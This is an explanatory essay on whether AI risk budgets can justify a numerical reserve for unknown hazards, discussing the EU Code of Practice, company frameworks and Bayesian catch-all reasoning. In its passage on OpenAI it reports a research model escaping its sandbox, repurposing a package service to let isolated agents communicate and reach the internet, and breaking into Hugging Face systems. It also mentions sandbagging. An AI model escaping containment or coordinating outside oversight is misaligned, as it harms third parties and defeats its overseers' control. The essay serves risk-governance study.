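# Whether a numerical reserve for unknown AI hazards can be justified

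## What would a reserve for unknown AI hazards be?

A reserve for unknown AI hazards is the part of an accepted level of risk that a regulator or developer holds back for dangers nobody has identified. The idea belongs to a kind of safety regulation in which an authority decides how often a disaster is tolerable and then asks designers to show that their system stays below that frequency. In aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

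In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI developers state their risk tolerance in similar terms, for example as a maximum yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They found no developer that had explicitly done so. Developers have mostly relied instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safety measures (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A full numerical budget for AI catastrophe is therefore still largely a proposal, although the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides for a safety margin.

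### The budget and its arithmetic

The risk target is the highest total probability of catastrophe, per year or per system, that a decision-maker will accept. Dividing the target into shares, one for each hazard, model or developer, produces a risk budget. The reserve is the share that belongs to no identified hazard. If T is the target, s₁ to sₙ are the shares for the n known hazards and R is the reserve, then

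T = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ + R

Assessors also produce a known-hazard estimate, K, which is the summed probability of catastrophe from all the hazards they have identified and assessed. A system passes if K is no larger than T − R. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes the same subtraction for crewed spaceflight.

Adding probabilities like this is only accurate when they are small. Five independent hazards with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one strikes, not 100%. But five independent chances of 1 in 50,000 combine to 0.99996 in 10,000, and no estimate of an AI catastrophe is precise enough for the difference from 1 in 10,000 to matter. Where hazards overlap, the sum overstates the total, which is the safer error. The sum is sure to err in that direction only if the estimate for each hazard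 already counts the ways the others could set it off. Adding over time is also accurate only when the total is small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts a cumulative hazard H to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means a probability of about 11%. At 1 in 10,000 a year, simple addition and the exact formula both give roughly 0.3% over thirty years.

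The figures in this example are invented only to show the arithmetic. A regulator sets a target of 1 in 10,000 a year, recognises four classes of hazard and holds back 20%.

| Part of the budget | Share of the target | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Cyberattack | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Infrastructure failure | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
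| Reserve | 20% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Risk target | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

The reserve equals each of the other shares only because 80% divided by four is 20%. Without a reserve, each class would get 1 in 40,000, and with a reserve of half the target, 1 in 80,000. A developer who estimated the risk of biological misuse at 1 in 45,000 would pass without a reserve but fail with the 20% one. A less strict regulator might test only the sum of the four risks, which here may not exceed 1 in 12,500. A developer could then run a higher biological risk by keeping the other three low.

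Comparing a reserve for unknown AI hazards to a cost reserve is helpful up to a point. Managers spend a cost reserve, so by the end of the project anyone can see whether it was large enough. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, note that people can observe a cost overrun but can only infer a new system's probability of loss from models. A year without a catastrophe gives a regulator almost no evidence of whether 1 in 50,000 was the right amount to hold back.

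When somebody discovers a new hazard, it needs a share of its own, which the regulator can take from the reserve or from the existing classes. A regulator who always draws on the reserve will eventually run out of it, and by then a series of discoveries will have shown that the original list of hazards was too short.

Some budgets have no line for unknown hazards. In *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring AI risk during operation, Banerjee and Raju (2026) write total risk as approximately the sum of three parts: datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms. Their total is an expected amount of harm, not a probability. They call the sum "a deliberately restricted first approximation" and say that more components could be added for other sources, such as human oversight or interactions among several AI systems. All the additions they mention are for sources somebody has already named.

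### Unknown and underappreciated hazards

An unknown hazard is a way a catastrophe could happen that nobody making the assessment has thought of. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, the gases seemed safe because they were neither flammable nor very toxic. Nobody considered that they might destroy the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the mechanism in 1974.

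An underappreciated hazard is one that assessors identified but judged far too unlikely. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas leaked past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a booster joint, and ruptured the external fuel tank. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimate largely to overconfidence after earlier successful flights and to poor validation. They put the later loss of Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam punctured its wing, in the same class. Dezfuli and colleagues restrict the label to hazards that people underestimate because they lack knowledge of how the danger arises, and exclude those that nobody has yet analysed in detail.

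Underestimated hazards and unknown hazards need different corrections. If assessors suspect that they have underestimated the risk of cyberattack, they can raise their estimate or widen its range. They can do neither for a hazard that has no entry. NASA's margins cover both kinds of hazard, while the reserve in the budget above covers only unknown ones, so a figure from one scheme cannot be used in the other without adjustment.

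Whether a hazard is unknown also depends on who is assessing it. If a rival laboratory has described a hazard but the assessors haven't read about it, it is unknown to them, so part of any reserve covers hazards that a more thorough search would have found. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible AI catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. It proposes that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and pass them to insurance underwriters, who would estimate their probabilities and losses. Each round moves some events out of the unimagined group. If that works, the case for a given size of reserve should weaken as the scenarios accumulate, though nobody can count the events that remain unimagined.

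### Knight's distinction

Much of the dispute goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. In the opening chapter, he describes risk as "a quantity susceptible of measurement". He argued that firms can plan for risk and that profit comes from uncertainty. Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for a state in which nobody can give an outcome a well-founded probability.

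*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* uses three examples to distinguish kinds of probability. Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. An insurer cannot do that for a house fire, but can group houses and count how many burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and must rely on an estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". An AI catastrophe looks much more like the factory decision than the house fire.

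Both sides of the present argument can find support in Knight. He thought the insurer's position differed from the manufacturer's only in degree, since no case is absolutely unique and a loose enough notion of similarity will always place it in some group. He also observed that people facing a single decision still express their opinion as a probability, and act on it as they would on any other probability. He saw that for an isolated choice it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. A regulator deciding whether to license one AI system faces roughly that kind of choice.

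Unknown hazards pose a harder problem than the factory owner's, because the factory owner knows what failure would look like. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish Knightian uncertainty from what the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty. They take Knightian uncertainty to mean that the events can be listed but not given probabilities, whereas under radical uncertainty people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. They place frontier AI under radical uncertainty. Knight allowed for something similar in one sentence, which mentions occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

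### The two positions

Critics hold that a number for hazards nobody has identified can only be a guess, and that putting it in a budget makes it look better supported than it is. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the fullest version of this argument, applied to forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a theory of how the system works, or from personal judgment. For AI extinction, they argue, there are no comparable past cases and no adequate theory, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". A model also cannot estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, which is close to what a reserve would have to do. They object to using such figures in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them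 an explanation, but they accept that companies may find forecasts helpful. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further, arguing that it makes little sense to speak of "risks" where both the harm and its probability are unknown. On this view a 20% reserve is arbitrary, because nothing supports 20 over another number, and falsely precise, because the figure is more exact than the evidence allows.

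Defenders reply that a budget contains a figure for unknown hazards even if nobody writes it down. If the rules let known hazards use up the entire target, passing a system assumes that unlisted hazards add no risk. Defenders consider this implicit zero the least believable figure available. Benjamin and colleagues say that leaving out a margin is "tantamount to assuming" that unknown and underappreciated risks are small next to the known ones. They point out that engineers routinely hold reserves for cost, schedule and mass, and accept the uncertainty in them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and calls for "ample buffer in risk assessed" to cover hazards of which assessors are unaware. Defenders prefer an honest rough figure to a precise total that leaves out part of the risk without saying so.

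### What kind of figure is it?

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "20%" can be an estimate, a convention or a choice about how cautious to be, and calling it arbitrary means something different in each case.

The reserve can be read as an estimate of the risk from unknown hazards. In the invented budget, the figure would mean that the yearly chance of catastrophe from something off the list is about 1 in 50,000. Calling it arbitrary would then mean that it is unsupported, and the only good answer would be evidence. NASA's margins were meant to be estimates of this kind, with a starting value drawn from the history of similar systems. However, a fixed percentage is an odd way to express an estimate. If the regulator tightened the target tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, a 20% reserve would fall to 1 in 500,000, although nothing about the unknown hazards had changed. A sincere estimate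 might also be larger than the whole target, at 1 in 5,000, say. No division of the budget could then accommodate it, and the system should fail however well it scores on the known hazards.

A reserve could be a convention, a figure chosen so that all assessors apply the same rule, like a speed limit or the 5% level in statistical tests. The figure would be arbitrary in the sense that a nearby one would have served as well. Its defenders can admit this, since a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is not wrong just because 48 would also have worked. Stronger objections would be that the figure lies outside any sensible range, or that its users have forgotten it is a convention and begun to quote it as a finding.

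The figure may also express how much benefit a society or a company is willing to forgo as protection against what it cannot assess. Calling it arbitrary in this sense means that somebody imposed it without giving reasons, or without the standing to decide for the people who bear the risk. Data cannot settle that complaint, just as data alone did not produce the target of 1 in 10,000. A stricter target of 1 in 12,500 with no reserve would place the same limit on each of the four classes, 1 in 50,000, but the total would be described differently. With the reserve, the regulator presents 1 in 10,000 as a limit on catastrophe from every source, whereas the stricter target limits only the hazards on the list. Anyone who reads the stricter target as a limit on everything is again implicitly assigning zero risk to unlisted hazards.

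So showing that no evidence favours 20% over 10% or 40% weakens the case for the reserve as an estimate, though not as a convention. But anyone who defends it only as a convention cannot justifiably tell the public that the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe is 1 in 50,000.

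## Do AI rules and company policies already contain such a reserve?

European rules already require AI developers to keep a margin between the risk they assess and the risk they accept, but let them choose its size. The requirement is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the chapter to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones on the market. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties, although following it is not conclusive proof.

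### The European safety margin

Measure 4.1 of the Code governs how a signatory decides whether a model is safe enough. For each systemic risk it has identified, the company normally sets tiers, which are danger levels defined mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company may build risk estimates into its tiers but does not have to. It must explain how it will use the tiers to judge each identified risk and the "overall systemic risk", and why this keeps both acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the company from going ahead until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment.

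When signatories apply these criteria, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for changes in the danger itself, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It must also allow for errors in the assessment, because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities or because similar assessments have been inaccurate, and for people bypassing safeguards or switching them off. Measure 4.1 doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it.

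Under Measure 7.2, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a justification for accepting a model's risks, including "details of the safety margins incorporated", before it puts the model on the market. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In principle, the AI Office could compare signatories' margins and ask why one was smaller than the rest.

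That comparison would only work if the companies used comparable units, which Measure 3.4 does not require. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be entirely qualitative. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", and an "unlikely" probability paired with a "high" impact. Only the last example uses a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. One signatory could therefore give details by reporting a margin of 20%, and another by explaining in a paragraph that it had been cautious.

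### Does the margin reach hazards nobody has identified?

On a plain reading, the margin is not a reserve for unknown hazards. Companies apply their criteria and the margin "to each identified systemic risk", so a hazard they have not identified has no margin. The errors that the margin allows for are also errors about identified risks. It mainly protects against underappreciated hazards.

A regulator who wanted more could find some support in the text. Companies must judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk, and the natural meaning of "overall" includes whatever the list leaves out. The "historical accuracy of similar assessments" could cover assessments that missed a hazard as well as those that misjudged one. Under a recital, the chapter should also be read in the light of its purpose, so that it remains "future-proof". This reading is possible but strained, because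 the evidence companies must use for the decision comes from identifying and analysing risks, and neither step produces an estimate for a risk that nobody found.

A margin on each hazard can still leave as much of the target unused as a reserve would. Suppose the regulator in the invented budget kept the target of 1 in 10,000, allowed each of the four hazards 1 in 40,000, and required every estimate to be at least 20% below its limit. Each estimate could then be at most 1 in 50,000, and the four together at most 1 in 12,500. That would leave a risk of 1 in 50,000 unused, the same amount as the 20% reserve. But the regulator created this slack to absorb errors in the four estimates, so it cannot also be counted on to cover an unknown hazard. If the true risks were 25% higher than estimated, the known hazards alone could reach 1 in 10,000, leaving nothing for a fifth.

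The Code mostly deals with unknown hazards by requiring companies to look for them. Signatories must assess a specified set of risks and compile a list of other possible ones, using information about incidents, near misses and models already in use. Their tests must include open-ended work "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". The Code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but the only step it bases on this principle is that companies should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. These measures should make the list more complete, but they don't specify how much risk a company should assume it has missed.

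### What twelve companies had promised

The Code requires each signatory to write a safety framework, a document setting out how it manages severe risks. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria from the risk management framework that Campos and colleagues had proposed. Campos also co-wrote the scoring study, so one of the assessors had helped write the standard.

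A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, and up to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. One researcher initially scored governance, another initially scored everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The standard was deliberately demanding, since it came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

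No company scored above 10% for commitments to identify unknown risks. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". None of them described a process designed to find new kinds of risk. Nine of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on monitoring their deployed models for novel risks. Promising to search for unknown risks is much less demanding than keeping a reserve, so a company that has not made that promise is unlikely to have set aside part of its accepted risk for hazards that a search might miss.

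A reserve also needs a risk target, and Stelling and colleagues, like Campos and colleagues before them, found no company that stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Several companies defined the harm but not the probability of it that they would accept. xAI referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind declined to set explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but the researchers saw no sign that the company had connected it to any model of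 how harm would occur.

These scores are evidence about companies' documents, not their practices. For example, the researchers did not count research papers, so they left out Anthropic's 2022 account of open-ended red-teaming. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. Some of the documents are now out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The findings are good evidence that company frameworks lacked numerical targets in 2025, but they do not show what every company's current policy contains.

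### OpenAI and the "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI has written about unidentified hazards more openly than most developers, so it is easier to see how its rules handle them. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of five main elements. It listed four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI admitted that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to keep checking whether it needed a new category, using outside research and monitoring for misuse.

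OpenAI's admission that its list of categories was incomplete did not change its deployment rule. The company graded each category as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed itself to deploy a model that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. A model could score medium in all four categories and still pass, so the rule implicitly set the reserve for unknown hazards at zero.

OpenAI did give a reason to think the gap might be small. It had chosen the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. If the set is good, even an unforeseen catastrophe might require, for example, a highly autonomous model, which would raise a score that OpenAI was already monitoring. This argument is reasonable for familiar capabilities used in unfamiliar ways. It doesn't cover a catastrophe that requires no capability in the four categories, and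 OpenAI could check the set only against scenarios it had already imagined.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five conditions that a capability had to meet before the company would track it. Two of them exclude unknown hazards by definition, because they require an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm and evaluations that can measure the capability. OpenAI could still study capabilities that failed the conditions as "Research Categories", but somebody had already named all five that it listed, including sandbagging (performing differently in safety tests than in real use). The conditions are a reasonable way to allocate safety work, since engineers cannot build a safeguard against something they cannot describe, but they are less suitable for deciding what counts towards the total risk.

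OpenAI's list has also changed without any new hazard being discovered. Persuasion was a tracked category in 2023 but was on neither list in 2025. A similar category, "harmful manipulation", appeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law. A company with a numerical reserve would need a rule for such changes, because otherwise it could drop a known hazard from its list and treat the reserve as covering it.

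The 2026 framework defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", among them the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The word "foreseeable" largely excludes hazards nobody has foreseen. The threshold of 50 deaths is also far lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. A probability target would have to specify which level of harm it applied to, because smaller disasters are normally more likely than larger ones.

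OpenAI says that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not specify their size, but as an example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This margin shifts the burden of proof rather than subtracting an amount from a total. It offers protection because a model treated as having crossed a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but it does not cover dangers for which no threshold exists.

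OpenAI's most recent account of its methods, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), relies more heavily on containment. It describes several layers of protection that apply from training to public release. A report in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists them as the alignment of the model itself, restrictions on what it can reach, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm, or alert staff in time to intervene. Such layers can help against hazards nobody has listed. For example, a system with no internet connection stops a model from doing anything online during training, including things nobody foresaw. The layers presumably reduce the unknown risk, but nobody knows by how much, so a regulator could not use them to set the size of a reserve.

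OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July 2026, in which a research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is hard to say whether this was an unknown hazard. OpenAI had already warned of the general danger in 2025, saying that a model able to bypass sandboxing (isolation from other systems) could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But the route was more unusual. According to 日本時事新聞, the model turned an internal service for managing software packages into a message board for agents that were supposed to be separated from each other, and reached the internet through the same service.

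The hazard was at most underappreciated if assessors describe it broadly, as a model escaping its sandbox, but it may well have been unknown if they describe it as this particular route. So the size of a reserve depends partly on how assessors write the list of hazards. A budget with one broad line for loss of control needs less in reserve than a budget that lists individual ways out of a sandbox, if the estimate on the broad line allows for routes nobody has worked out. Two developers who write their lists differently could therefore hold back different percentages and be equally cautious.

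### Ratings that cannot be added up

Companies usually have no total for the risk they accept, so they could not hold back a share of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes this to the use of capabilities as a proxy for risk. A capability threshold reflects whether harm is possible, but often omits outside circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who might want to cause it. This makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they are no longer tied to a concrete accident. The paper describes how to connect acceptance criteria to harm as an unsolved problem, and classifies it as a conflict with established risk management, not just a failure to apply agreed methods.

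Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems* found that the baselines vary and include human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues report that, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. This reasoning may be reasonable for a single company, but if every developer follows it, each increase can look acceptable while the total keeps rising. A reserve needs a fixed total, which a test of marginal risk does not supply.

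Ratings in words cause a further difficulty because they can't be used in arithmetic. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating is useful and obliges OpenAI to use stronger safeguards, but nobody can derive from it the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, with or without those safeguards. "Critical" ranks above "high", but nobody can say how many "high" ratings equal a "critical" one, or subtract 20% from "critical".

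Companies give figures for what they can measure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. OpenAI has no comparable unit for the danger that the monitoring is meant to reduce.

A regulator could assign numbers to the words, but ordinary verbal categories are probably too wide for this to help. If "unlikely" meant a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, four unlikely hazards would add up to between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 2,500. The gap between those totals is eighteen times the 1 in 50,000 reserve in the invented budget. The regulator could not tell whether the known hazards were within the 1 in 10,000 target, so the reserve would hardly affect the decision. Narrower categories would help only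 if assessors could reliably tell them apart.

A company could instead tighten its rules without using numbers, for instance by deploying only models rated "low" when it previously accepted "medium". This might make unforeseen disasters less likely too, since a less capable model can probably do less damage of any kind. But the company still could not say how much total risk it had accepted.

OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, could eventually make the treatment of unknown hazards explicit. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that this should ideally amount to a full safety case. It called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged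 how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Anyone arguing that a system's total risk is acceptable has to account for hazards that are not on the list, even if only by assuming they are negligible.

Measures 3.4, 4.1 and 7.2 of the EU Code do not prevent a developer from stating a numerical reserve now, but the developer would first have to name and defend a risk target. A company also takes on less legal risk if it publishes no number. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A stated limit is easier to break than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

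## Can a probability be given to hazards nobody has thought of?

A developer that published a reserve would still have to explain where the number came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the three usual grounds for a probability of human extinction from AI: past cases, theory and personal judgment. It is even harder to give a probability to unknown hazards, because the forecaster cannot describe how the event would happen.

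### Past cases, theory and judgment

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from a reference class, a group of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in one city. Choosing a different group might shift the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that car insurance differs only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

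Past hazard assessments make a better reference class than unknown hazards, which have in common only that nobody listed them. An assessor could collect assessments of earlier technologies and count the disasters caused by hazards they didn't list, which would measure how good people are at listing hazards. Steele and Stefánsson defend this kind of reasoning in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They argue that people who have been surprised in novel or complex situations have grounds to expect more surprises in the next such situation, and radical technological change is one of their main examples.

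The estimate's weak point is its assumption that AI resembles the earlier technologies. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) applies to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's remark that nuclear power had not had enough time to "express" its dangers. If the remark also holds for AI, AI's own record is too short to use, and the estimate depends on how closely an AI model resembles a reactor or a spacecraft.

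A theory can sometimes support a probability when there are no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wrecked civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. There cannot be one for an unknown hazard, because an assessor who understood the mechanism would have put the hazard on the list. At best, a theory could set an upper limit on the probability by identifying a condition that every route to catastrophe must meet. For example, a model that nobody can run cannot cause a disaster. A deployed model is much less constrained, and nobody has turned its constraints into a probability.

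The remaining source for such a probability is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters said at most a hundredth of that.

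Track records cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Their scores differ only slightly, and only on events less likely than that. Someone would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The first number grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give. If ε were 1 in 50,000, the size of the reserve in the invented budget, the first number would rise to about six billion billion.

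Forecasters could build a track record by predicting smaller surprises, such as whether next year's reported AI incidents will include a type missing from today's list. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour forecasts of AI milestones, because the answers arrive soon enough to measure forecasters' skill. But skill at predicting common surprises might not carry over to catastrophes.

They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that an assessor must allow for mistakes in the assessment itself, and that this allowance often outweighs the assessed risk when that risk is small. They agree, but infer that the allowance will always be a guess because no model can supply it. This inference is slightly too strong. A model cannot check itself, but people can count how often past models missed something. That count is evidence about the next model, though it is weaker the less the next model resembles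 the past ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as empirical. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and they accept that better evidence could change their view. Statisticians and philosophers have raised objections that more evidence about AI might not remove.

### "Something else"

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives. The probabilities must add up to one across all the possibilities, so the list of possibilities must be complete. *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014) includes part of a debate, published in 1962, in which the statistician George Barnard objected that nobody can ever list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, replied that anyone can complete a list by adding a catch-all, the hypothesis "something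 else". He thought its probability would be vague but "definitely very small". Dennis Lindley was happy to call it ε, the letter mathematicians use for small quantities. Barnard pointed out that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

A regulator can turn the catch-all into a definite question. If an AI catastrophe happens next year, what is the chance, c, that its cause is missing from the list? The known hazards then make up 1 − c of the total, so if K is the known-hazard estimate,

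total risk = K / (1 − c)

In the invented budget, K can be at most 1 in 12,500. If K is at that limit and c is 20%, the total is 1 in 10,000, which is the target. Read as an estimate, a 20% reserve implies that one catastrophe in five would come from a hazard not on the list.

In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony gave the catch-all, which leaves room for hypotheses nobody has proposed yet, a place in a formal theory of scientific reasoning. His *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, restates the theory's central principle that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability that evidence could lead scientists to accept it. However, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence* that Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number, and they agree with him. Scientists can judge how plausible a new theory is by comparing it with rival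 theories, but a catch-all has no content to compare.

Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, compares the catch-all to a container of names. Nobody knows how big the container is or how many names it holds, and even someone who could read the names would not know what theories they stood for. He concludes that people sometimes cannot even call the catch-all "unlikely", let alone give it a numerical probability.

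People can have opinions about things they cannot specify. De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* gives the example of someone new to cinema, who may well think that a film belongs to a genre they have never heard of. Many scientists likewise believe that nobody has yet formulated the correct theory of what they study. The reserve is less mysterious than these cases, because the regulator has already defined what counts as a catastrophe and only how it would happen is unknown. It therefore makes sense to ask how likely a catastrophe is from a hazard nobody has listed. Assessors run into trouble when they try to revise their answer.

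### What would count as evidence?

To update a probability, a Bayesian needs likelihoods, the chances of seeing the evidence if each hypothesis were true. Barnard asked Savage for the probability that a penny lands heads given the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and said that nobody knows. The philosopher Wesley Salmon made the same complaint about scientific theories in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calling the likelihood on the catch-all "totally intractable" because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

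Assessors can set a numerical reserve for unknown hazards, but they cannot say how far to reduce it when a safety test finds nothing, because they have no way to know how likely the test was to detect a hazard nobody has described. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular dangerous tendency, and they run a test that has a 90% chance of revealing it and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 1.1%. Now suppose they also give a 10% probability to the model having some dangerous tendency that nobody has described. After the same test result, that probability would fall to 1.1% if the test had a 90% chance of revealing the tendency, fall to 5.3% if the chance was 50%, and stay at 10% if the test could not detect it at all.

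Surprising results are easier to interpret. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which would happen about once in 3,000 visits to a careless kitchen and once in ten billion visits to a careful one. It then occurs to her that her test strips might be contaminated, in which case every result would be positive. If she had given that explanation a 1% chance at the start and split the remaining 99% equally between a careful and a careless kitchen, its probability would now be about 98%.

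Even if "something else" is very improbable, as Savage thought, that does not make it safe to leave out. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, make the general point that even implausible alternatives can matter to a Bayesian calculation. A test result that no listed hazard can explain gives a regulator good reason to raise the reserve, even though nobody can calculate by how much.

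Salmon avoided the problem by comparing only named theories. The catch-all cancels out of the ratio between two of them, so scientists can say that one theory is ten times as probable as another without knowing how probable either is. Similarly, the inspector in Wenmackers and Romeijn's example can say that a careless kitchen is over three million times as probable as a careful one, although she cannot give a probability for either. A regulator could use such ratios to decide whether biological misuse deserves more attention than cyberattack, but not to check a system against a risk target, because the target limits the total risk from all hazards, including those nobody has thought of.

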